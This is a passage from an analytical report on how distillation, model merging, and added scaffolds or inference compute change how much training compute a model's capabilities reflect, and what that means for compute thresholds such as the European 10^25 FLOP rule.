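The compute figures are estimates. The distillation figure includes running the original Llama model as the teacher. The fine-tuning figure covers one pass over the long reasoning examples, assuming they were as long as DeepSeek's. The reinforcement learning figure assumes the same chip speed as for R1.

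NVIDIA's steps add up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and none exceeds about 2% of the European threshold. Composer 2.5, by contrast, needed an enormous final step. Artificial Analysis ranked the resulting NVIDIA model, Ultra, as the most intelligent open model in April 2025. Ultra scored 76.0% on GPQA Diamond and 80.8% on AIME 2024, level with the scores OpenAI had reported for o1 four months earlier.

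With Ultra's long reasoning switched off, the fine-tuned model scored 46.0% on GPQA Diamond, barely above the original Llama. Nearly all of the 23-point gain from fine-tuning therefore depended on the model writing much longer answers, which shifts part of the computation from training to use. The final model scored 56.6% with long reasoning off, so the later training stages added gains that did not depend on long answers.

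NVIDIA ran reinforcement learning on an earlier fine-tuned version of its model, even though later versions scored higher, because starting from the earlier one produced a better final model. The best model at one step therefore isn't always the best start for the next, and a regulator that tests a model partway through a chain may misjudge how capable the final model will be.

The small steps also depended on a base model that took far more compute to train. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, nearly four times the European threshold. NVIDIA added a little over 1% to that compute. It has since pretrained large models of its own, such as the 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

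### Counting the teacher

The compute attributed to a distilled model depends on which training steps are counted. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student took 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, at least 4,000 times less than the European threshold. But Alibaba had pretrained the Qwen2.5 series on up to 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the base model. Training the teacher took a similar amount.

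| What the count includes | Qwen 32B student (FLOP) | Llama-Nemotron Ultra (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The last developer's own steps | 2 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Those steps and the base model | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Those steps, the base model and DeepSeek-R1 as teacher | 7.0 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^25 |

For the Qwen student, the widest count is about 3,500 times the narrowest but still below 10^25. For Ultra, the base model determines whether the total exceeds 10^25, and including the outside teacher hardly changes that total.

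Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use a formula that makes the choice explicit. With the usual approximations it becomes

compute ≈ 6 × S × D + 2 × T × D + 6 × T × E,

where S and T are the parameters of student and teacher, D is the number of tokens the student learns from, and E is the number on which the teacher trained. The first term is the student's training, the middle one the teacher's work in supplying probabilities, and the last the teacher's own training. The researchers switch the last two terms on or off, depending on whether the teacher already exists and whether its outputs can serve many students.

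"Distillation Scaling Laws" compares distillation with ordinary pretraining, using a formula that predicts the student's loss and experiments with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If a good teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student for the same compute, up to an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. If the developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary pretraining always does better. Distillation therefore moves much of the compute into an earlier run, which somebody else may have done, but doesn't reduce the total needed to reach a given loss from scratch.

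The same study gives a rough idea of how much compute a rule would miss if it counted only the student's training. For students above about 10 billion parameters and total budgets above about 10^25 FLOP, the best plan splits compute equally between training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher, so the count would include only a third of the total. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, so the exact share is unreliable.

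There are good reasons not to add all of a teacher's compute to each student's total, and any proposal to count that compute has to address them. DeepSeek trained six students on R1's outputs for its own release, and NVIDIA trained several more. Counting R1's compute in full would add 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to each student's total, including that of the 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored below GPT-4o in science.

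A developer may also not know every model whose outputs it has trained on. Guo and colleagues report that the web pages used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say that they used only naturally occurring web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately include OpenAI's output in the last phase of pretraining. But they accept that the model may have learned from it indirectly. Any developer that pretrains on recent web pages has the same problem.

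### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student that copied its teacher's probabilities perfectly would be exactly as good as the teacher. Repeated rounds of distillation can therefore produce a model better than the first teacher only if something besides copying improves the students.

The scaling law of Busbridge and colleagues reflects this. It predicts the student's loss as

student loss = teacher loss + gap,

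where the gap shrinks as the student gets more parameters and more tokens. Since the gap is always positive, the formula itself never puts a student ahead. The experiments did produce some students that beat their teachers, so the law is only an approximation in that region. They also showed that a better teacher can produce a worse student. Beyond a certain point the teacher's predictions become too hard for the student to imitate, an effect known as the capacity gap. A developer with a small model can't simply pick the strongest teacher available and expect the strongest student.

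Research on self-distillation, in which teacher and student have the same design, also suggests a limit. Mobahi and colleagues showed in 2020 that each round regularises the model, pushing it towards simpler solutions. A few rounds can reduce overfitting, but further rounds make the model too simple and worsen its performance. Their theory covers a much simpler kind of model than a chatbot and assumes that no new information is added between rounds.

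DeepSeek let new information in. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, it had the intermediate R1 answer problems several times, discarded wrong or unreadable answers, and trained a fresh copy of V3-Base on the rest, together with data on other subjects. The fresh copy scored 78.1% on AIME 2024, against 74.0% for the model that had written the mathematics answers. It also gained about a point on LiveCodeBench and half a point on GPQA Diamond. The likely reason is the filter: the student saw its teacher's successes without its failures. (On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, the score fell from 28.2% to 24.9%.)

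The final R1 solves 79.8% of AIME problems in a single attempt. With 64 attempts per problem, it scores 86.7% when the most common answer counts, and it finds the right answer at least once for 90% of problems. A student trained on answers filtered this way could in principle approach those higher figures. But the remaining 10% of problems would yield no correct examples, so this source of improvement runs out unless the student can solve problems that its teacher never could.

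DeepSeek's full sequence of models shows little sign of runaway improvement. R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning alone, scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 and 75.8% on GPQA Diamond. After two rounds of fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning, the final R1 scored 79.8% and 71.5%. The extra rounds greatly improved writing, programming and the ability to follow instructions, but reasoning in mathematics and science changed little.

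NVIDIA had a similar result. After fine-tuning on R1's answers, Ultra scored 66.4% on GPQA Diamond, close to R1's 71.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 76.0%. Bercovich and colleagues conclude that a student can't pass its teacher through distillation alone and needs large-scale reinforcement learning to do so. I would put it less strictly, given DeepSeek's filtered round, but in both cases the larger gains required checking whether answers were right.

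A first round of distillation may also fail to transfer much of the teacher's ability. DeepSeek and NVIDIA both trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on R1's answers, but NVIDIA's dataset was far larger. DeepSeek's student scored 50.4% on AIME 2024, and NVIDIA's scored 62.5% after fine-tuning alone. For programming, Bercovich and colleagues increased the number of examples from 25,000 to 736,000, and scores were still rising at the largest size.

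An early objection to distillation was that the student copies only how its teacher sounds. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2023 paper by Gudibande and colleagues that Lu cites, found that a student can pick up its teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. The R1 students show that this doesn't always happen, since one scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, which it couldn't have done by copying style alone. Two differences in their training probably mattered. The answers they learned from included the working, and DeepSeek had removed the wrong ones.

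The objection may still hold for factual knowledge, because DeepSeek reported its students' results only in mathematics, science and programming. Narrow skills clearly transfer. *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B*, from Together AI, which sells training services, describes a student that used to answer in Thai when asked for Lao. After distillation, it reached 93% of its teacher's score in Lao translation.

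### The dispute of 2026

DeepSeek and NVIDIA used open-weight models or models of their own. The political dispute concerns closed models, whose owners forbid competitors from training on their outputs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models, in breach of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate, widely used method that leading companies apply to their own models. It objected that competitors were acquiring its models' abilities at a fraction of the cost, and that the resulting models were unlikely to keep its safeguards.

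In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba, in a letter seen by Reuters. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the AI company SenseTime. He called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation to compress models. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

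In September, the American government sided with Anthropic when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies said DeepSeek had used such data to train V3 and R1, and that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Ten days later, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

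The published volumes are not enough to determine how important distillation was. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they would contain 16 billion tokens. That is nearly four times the size of the dataset DeepSeek used to train its six student models, so it could matter a great deal in post-training, but it is only about 0.1% of the text on which Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. The agencies may have better evidence, but the public figures are not enough to support calling distillation "the core".

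If the allegation against Moonshot is right and the data went into K2 or K2.5, then both Composer models were also trained indirectly on Claude's outputs, and the accounting of their compute leaves out Claude's.

Government action has so far been limited. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the United States had not put the accused companies on its trade blacklist over distillation, and the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on the practice. Anthropic had added technical defences. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting sales of American AI chips to certain foreign data centres (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), which limits the supply of computation but doesn't regulate distillation itself.

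### How close the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an Artificial Analysis index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368.

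The lag depends on the date it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

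A lag of two or three months leaves enough time for distillation. DeepSeek's main training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took less than two weeks in total, so a company could collect a new model's answers and train on them well within 64 days. But lags can also be short because companies read the same research, buy similar data and learn from a rival's release which abilities are possible. Llama 3.1 405B had a shorter lag than R1 or Kimi K3, and the agencies accuse neither Meta nor Amazon of anything in their advisory.

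Followers also need a lot of computation of their own. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would be surprising if its models got most of their capability from copying other models' answers.

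Future lags may not help distinguish the two causes either. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in releasing models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5 to both the new chip rules and tighter defences at OpenAI and Anthropic. Since the two came within weeks of each other, a longer lag in 2027 would be consistent with either.

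## Merging separately trained models

Distillation transfers ability from one model to another through text. A developer with the parameters of several models can instead merge them directly. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes merging as a computationally efficient alternative to retraining a model or running several together. Averaging four models of a trillion parameters each takes about 4 × 10^12 FLOP, less than a trillionth of the European threshold.

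### How the parameters combine

The simplest method is to average. Each parameter of the new model is

λ × (its value in model A) + (1 − λ) × (its value in model B),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets A's share.

Task arithmetic works with changes instead of values. Subtracting a base model's parameters from those of a model fine-tuned on it leaves a "task vector", the list of changes that fine-tuning made. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) showed that adding several task vectors to the base can give one model that handles all the tasks:

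merged model = base + λ₁ × τ₁ + λ₂ × τ₂ + …

Here each τ is a task vector and each λ sets its strength. Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in a mathematics specialist and 0.47 in a coding specialist. The changes are +0.06 and −0.03, so adding both at full strength gives 0.53. Because the changes have opposite signs, the merge cancels part of what each specialist learned, which researchers call interference. A popular method called TIES is designed to reduce interference by dropping the smallest changes, choosing the stronger direction for each parameter and averaging only the changes in that direction. Another, DARE, deletes changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

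Routing avoids most of this mixing. The new model keeps parts of each specialist side by side, and a small added network, the router, decides which of them should process each token. In *FlexOlmo* (2025) the output is

Σ (router's weight for specialist i) × (output of specialist i),

summed over the few specialists that the router scores highest. The price is size, because every specialist adds parameters.

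Averaging and task arithmetic usually need models with a common ancestor. The units inside a neural network have no natural order, so two networks trained from scratch may do the same job with their units arranged differently. If unit 1 responds to dates and unit 2 to names in one network, and the reverse is true in the other, averaging gives two units that do neither job well. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep its arrangement. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments and reports that networks which shared part of their training can be merged without losing accuracy, whereas accuracy can collapse when the networks were trained entirely separately. Some researchers have tried to rearrange the units of unrelated networks to match before merging, but the merges described below all start from a shared base.

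### A merge that outdid its parents

*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024), from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, tested whether merging could produce a model good at something its parents did poorly. The team started with three 7-billion-parameter models, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. One was good at Japanese and the other two at mathematics in English. An evolutionary algorithm tried 1,000 merging recipes, scored each on 1,069 school mathematics problems in Japanese, and used the scores to choose which recipes to try next. The team then tested the best recipe on 250 other problems. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the working was in Japanese.

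| Model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6 |
| Mathematics parents | 18.4 and 30.0 |
| Merge by TIES, standard settings | 4.4 |
| Merge by DARE and TIES, standard settings | 35.2 |
| Best parent after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 |
| Evolved merge | 52.0 |
| Evolved merge with extra layers from the Japanese parent | 55.2 |
| GPT-4 | 78.8 |

The evolved merge scored 22 points higher than its best parent and solved some problems that none of its three parents had solved. But the test required both mathematics and Japanese, and each parent lacked one of these skills. The mathematics models could probably solve many more of the problems than they got credit for, because they lost marks when they couldn't explain their answers in Japanese. So this is good evidence that merging can combine existing skills, but much weaker evidence that it creates new ones.

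The recipe also mattered a great deal, since a standard merge of the same parents scored 4.4%. If each answer took about 300 tokens, the search for a good recipe used about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for the Japanese parent's extra pretraining on 100 billion tokens. Adding more models to the pool didn't help by itself. In a separate trial, eight irrelevant ones lowered the score from 50.0% to 40.8%.

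### Branches trained apart

Sakana worked with models that other people had already finished, but a developer can also plan the split in advance. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the developer copies a partly trained model, trains each copy on a different kind of text, such as scientific or legal writing, and adds the results to a collection of models that make predictions together. The copies exchange nothing during training, so the developer can train them on different machines at different times.

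For the same training compute, the collection predicted text better than a single ordinary model, including text from outside the branches' own subjects, and the advantage grew with the number of subjects. Collections trained on random portions of the data did poorly, so the gain depended on specialisation. This is the most direct evidence that a developer can split a large training run into smaller independent ones without losing performance. However, it comes from 2022 language models and covers only text prediction, not performance on difficult tasks.

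Later methods combine the separately trained models into one. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) joins their feedforward layers, which process each token separately, through a router. It averages the remaining layers and then fine-tunes the whole model. *FlexOlmo* avoids this joint training by training each module on its own dataset in a way that prepares it to work with the others. Tuning the router afterwards is optional.

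### Command A

*Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere, a Canadian AI company, used merging to build a 111-billion-parameter model for businesses. Cohere first fine-tuned its base model to follow instructions. From that model it trained six specialists, in code, safety, mathematics, languages, answering from retrieved documents, and long inputs, and averaged them into one. It then used reinforcement learning and related methods to train six new specialists from the averaged model, and averaged those. Finally, it trained the resulting model further on style and human preferences.

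The merged model scored on average 1.8% below the specialists in their own fields, with the largest losses in code. A short fine-tune at a low learning rate, so that each step changed the parameters only slightly, raised many scores to the specialists' level or above. Cohere also tried more complicated merging methods and found no significant benefit over weighted averages chosen by hand.

Getting this result required coordinating how the specialists were trained. Some specialists damaged the others' skills when merged, sometimes only because their training data was formatted slightly differently. Cohere therefore mixed a little data from other fields into each specialist's training, and concluded that consistency between specialists mattered more than how good each one was. Someone who merges models downloaded from strangers can't change their training in this way. Testing also took a lot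 of computation, because Cohere tracked about 500 measures and had to run each candidate merge to score it.

Merging can also solve a problem caused by joint training. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on several kinds of task at once made a corporate model worse at following instructions. The developers instead trained three specialist models from one checkpoint and merged them.

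### Diminishing returns and interference

A developer can't keep improving a model just by merging in more specialists. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models, with base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and up to nine specialists in mathematics, science and code. The average loss closely followed

loss = floor + A / (k + b),

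where k is the number of specialists, b is a small constant, and the floor and A depend on the size of the base model. Five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement between one and nine, and six gave about 90%. Benchmark scores levelled off sooner, at around three specialists in the tests on Llama models.

Merging averages the specialists' task vectors, so each new specialist shifts the mean less and the loss levels off. The loss levels off at a lower value when the base model is larger. With nine specialists, the average loss was 0.739 for a base model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.430 for one with 32 billion.

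Yadav and colleagues merged two to eight specialists built on Google's PaLM-2 and found that larger merges performed worse, though how much worse depended on the starting model. They compared each merged model with each specialist on its own task, so a score of 1 means equal performance. With 8 billion parameters, the score fell from 0.66 for two specialists to 0.39 for eight. It fell only from 0.91 to 0.86 when the specialists were built on a version of PaLM-2 that Google had already trained to follow instructions. *DivMerge* (2025) reports a similar decline for every merging method it compares.

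These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues averaged results over every possible choice of specialists, so a larger merge was more likely to include the relevant one. Yadav and colleagues measured how much of each specialist's skill survived. A larger merge covers more subjects but usually performs worse than each specialist in that specialist's own subject. It may still generalise well. On tasks that no specialist had trained for, merges of more than six large instruction-tuned models beat a single model trained on all the specialists' tasks together.

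How far each branch has moved from the base matters too. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) examined 22 merges in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, and seven performed far worse than their base model. One of these combined a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, both built on Qwen2.5-7B. The specialists solved 84% and 82% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, but the merged model solved 22%.

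To see when such failures begin, Lee and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on Japanese web pages and the other on medical abstracts. Their measure of interference grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. After a billion tokens each, the copies still merged safely. On the same trend, they would have reached the range where merges have been known to fail at about 36 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of Alibaba's largest pretraining dataset for the Qwen2.5 models. Raising the learning rate fivefold brought them into that range within another billion tokens. Both copies improved in their own subjects, but the merged model scored 20 points below the base model.

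There is no universal limit on how much extra training a model can have and still merge well, since Sakana's Japanese parent model had trained on 100 billion extra tokens and merged well with the right recipe. Lee and colleagues developed a repair that kept the worst merges close to the base model's performance, but largely by discarding the specialists' changes. The repaired Qwen merge scored 30% on harder mathematics problems, compared with 54% for the mathematics specialist.

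*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026), which merges five specialists trained with reinforcement learning, traces the interference to directions of change that the specialists share. Routing each question to the right specialist avoids this interference, but the developer then has to store five sets of changes and choose correctly every time.

### Merged models and the frontier

No published model built mainly by merging has led the field in general ability. Cohere's Command A beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on MATH, 80.0% to 68.5%, and on following instructions. But it trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science questions of GPQA, 50.8% to 65.0%. In Cohere's own tests, it also trailed DeepSeek V3 on the software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 26.8% to 45.8%.

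A stronger candidate is the 560-billion-parameter model described in *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (September 2025), which the Chinese delivery company Meituan made by fusing specialist models for science, code and agentic work. Meituan reports the best results of any open model on a set of complex reasoning tasks, which is a narrower claim than being the best model overall.

Merging may still contribute to frontier models as one step among many. Yadav and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 used it to combine versions of the same model, and by Raschka's measure Llama 3.1 405B was close behind the best closed models. According to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), frontier developers now often train specialists separately and then consolidate them, but merging their parameters often gives disappointing results. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes the other main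 approach, which is to distil the specialists into one student model. A compute rule must then also specify how to count the specialists' compute.

### Counting a shared ancestor

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, makes four copies, trains each on a different subject with another 1 × 10^24, and merges them. A rule that counts only the last step would record almost nothing. There are two obvious ways to include the earlier training:

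ancestor counted once: 5 × 10^24 + 4 × (1 × 10^24) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

parents' full totals: 4 × (5 × 10^24 + 1 × 10^24) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Counting the base model's compute three extra times moves the merged model from below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP to well above it.

Counting the shared ancestor's training once gives the amount of training actually carried out to produce the merged parameters. Adding the parents' totals counts that shared training once for each parent, so the result is too large. Adding the totals would be correct for four models trained from scratch, but such models usually can't be averaged because they lack the shared training that makes a merge work.

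The sum of the parents' totals can also grow without any additional training. If the developer divides the same 4 × 10^24 FLOP among ten branches instead of four, the total with the ancestor counted once stays at 9 × 10^24, but the sum of the parents' totals rises to 5.4 × 10^25. Repeated merges compound the problem. Cohere merged six specialists, trained six more from the result and merged those, so summing the parents' totals at each merge would count Command A's base model 36 times.

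The experiments support counting the ancestor's compute only once, since none of them suggests that copying the base makes it more valuable. The branches' compute also belongs in the total, because in Branch-Train-Merge it was worth at least as much as the same compute in one ordinary run. Even this smaller total may overstate capability. A seventh or eighth branch adds all its compute to the total but little to the model's capability, and a failed merge can be worse than the base. The branches in the example each use a fifth of the base's compute, so their weights might well be too far apart for plain averaging and need a router or more training.

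One practical advantage of adding the parents' totals is that a regulator can do it without knowing how the parents are related. The sum is a safe upper limit when their history is unknown. To count the shared ancestor only once, the regulator has to know that all four parents came from the same base, which requires a way to trace a model's ancestry.

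## Tools, scaffolds and longer thinking added after training

A developer or user can also change a model's instructions, its tools, the software that runs it, or the amount of computation it may use on each task, without changing its parameters. These changes need little or no training, and some improve results a great deal.

### How a fixed model gets better results

The easiest method is to change the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. A few solved examples show the model what kind of answer the user wants. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to work step by step. This helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out the intermediate steps gives it more computation before it answers.

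Tools help with work that language models do badly. With a calculator, a model can do arithmetic without errors. With a browser, it can find facts missing from its training data, and with a code interpreter, it can run a program and read the error message. A scaffold usually connects these tools in a loop, in which the model proposes an action, the software carries it out, and the model sees the result before choosing the next action. More elaborate scaffolds make the model write a plan first, or have a second copy of the model review the work.

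Another method is to let the model try many times and pick one answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, the chance of solving the problem within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts would solve it at least once in 20 attempts about 88% of the time. In programming, tests can often identify the correct answer. Where no such check exists, the user can take the most common answer (majority voting), but this fails whenever a wrong answer comes up more often than the right one.

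Finally, a model can reason for longer before it answers. Developers now train models to do this well, so longer reasoning usually involves both a training step and extra inference compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain

One technique may add ten points on a mathematics test and another five on a test of general knowledge, and the two numbers are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into a common unit. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score. Then

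compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

One example from Davidson and colleagues is a 2021 experiment with two sizes of GPT-3 on school mathematics problems. The researchers fine-tuned both models on the same 7,500 problems and trained a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct. The 6-billion-parameter model generated 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. It scored higher than the 175-billion-parameter model did without a verifier. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's compute-equivalent gain was more than 26. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the pretraining compute, but answering each question took about 200 times as much compute as it did without the verifier.

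They made similar estimates for more than a dozen techniques, some of which are forms of fine-tuning or distillation. The table gives a selection.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training (share of pretraining) | Inference cost (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one test, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
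| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on the best tests, none in translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | over 10 in programming | none | 80 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

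These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they were rough even in 2023. Davidson and colleagues took results from the papers that introduced each technique instead of running their own experiments. Those papers' authors had reason to choose tests on which the technique did well, and Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest gain they could calculate for each test. Some of the larger models used for comparison had also trained on too little data for their size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. When the researchers re-estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting using newer models, they got only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight datasets and no meaningful result on the eighth.

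The measure is also misleading on tests where more training compute barely improves the score, because C′ becomes enormous and even a modest technique looks equivalent to a huge increase in compute. For many scaffolds C′ doesn't exist, because no amount of pretraining lets a model run code or browse the web without the software to do so.

### GPT-4o and o1

The best-known later example is OpenAI's o1, which scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and raised the score on the hardest MATH benchmark problems from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of around 10 on GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems.

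With o1, OpenAI got the effect of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute by adding probably less than 10% more compute. Epoch AI argues that using the same compute to continue pretraining GPT-4o would have barely changed its performance. The compute figure and the assumption that o1 was built on GPT-4o are Epoch AI's best guesses, because OpenAI hasn't published either detail.

The extra training doesn't account for all of o1's gain, because o1 also used far more inference compute on each question. NVIDIA's results for Llama-Nemotron Ultra give a rough idea of how such a gain divides. Of Ultra's 33-point lead over Llama 3.1 405B on GPQA Diamond, about 13 points remained with long reasoning switched off, and the other 19 or so depended on longer answers. Those 19 points probably needed the training too, since NVIDIA had trained the model to use long reasoning. A count of training compute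 therefore omits the inference compute that also contributed to the gain.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how far inference can replace training. They start from a model trained with the most efficient balance of size and data. Its number of parameters and the computation it needs per token both grow with the square root of its training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses around 10^11 FLOP per token.

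By one estimate, raising inference compute 100- to 1,000-fold above that level can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute, after which performance usually stops improving. In mathematics and coding, performance keeps improving, and a 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold increase in inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

On these estimates, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 if it used up to 1,000 times the usual inference compute. Results from AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022, show a similar tradeoff between training and inference compute. A 300-million-parameter model that made a million attempts at each problem outperformed a 9-billion-parameter model that made a thousand attempts and had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. This is weak confirmation because Pistillo and Villalobos also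 drew on AlphaCode's data.

Whether the trade saves money depends on how much someone uses the model. The 10^26 model would be ten times as large, so it would need about 10^12 FLOP per token. The smaller model, at 1,000 times its normal inference compute, would need 10^14 FLOP for each token of its final answer. It saves about 10^26 FLOP in training but uses about 10^14 more for each token, so the saving is used up after roughly a trillion tokens of answers. A popular chatbot would soon produce that many, but someone who wanted answers to a few thousand hard questions would need far fewer. In fields such as hacking, a few answers may be enough to do harm.

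McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of inference compute directly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models in the same simple scaffold with token budgets far above the usual ones. The table shows the average gain over the highest budget other testers typically use.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
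|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains on the two software tests are small partly because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work,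 for example by running a program.

The effect is largest in hacking tasks. AISI estimated the time horizon of leading models, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an average attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost only around $10. Each doubling of the number of tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points.

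Newer models generally gained more from large inference budgets than older ones did. A training step can therefore raise a model's score at the usual budget and also increase how much the model gains from a larger one. A regulator that tests only at the usual budget will miss the second effect.

### How much a better scaffold adds

Most recent controlled tests of coding scaffolds have found small differences between them. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with specialised products from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in a simple loop of actions and observations as in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's scaffold. Raising Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

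In a larger comparison, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and repeated identical runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed a median of 13% of task outcomes, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was consistently best. Averaged over four models on a larger set of tasks, scores with Claude Code and with a minimal scaffold that had a single command-line tool differed by only 0.2 points.

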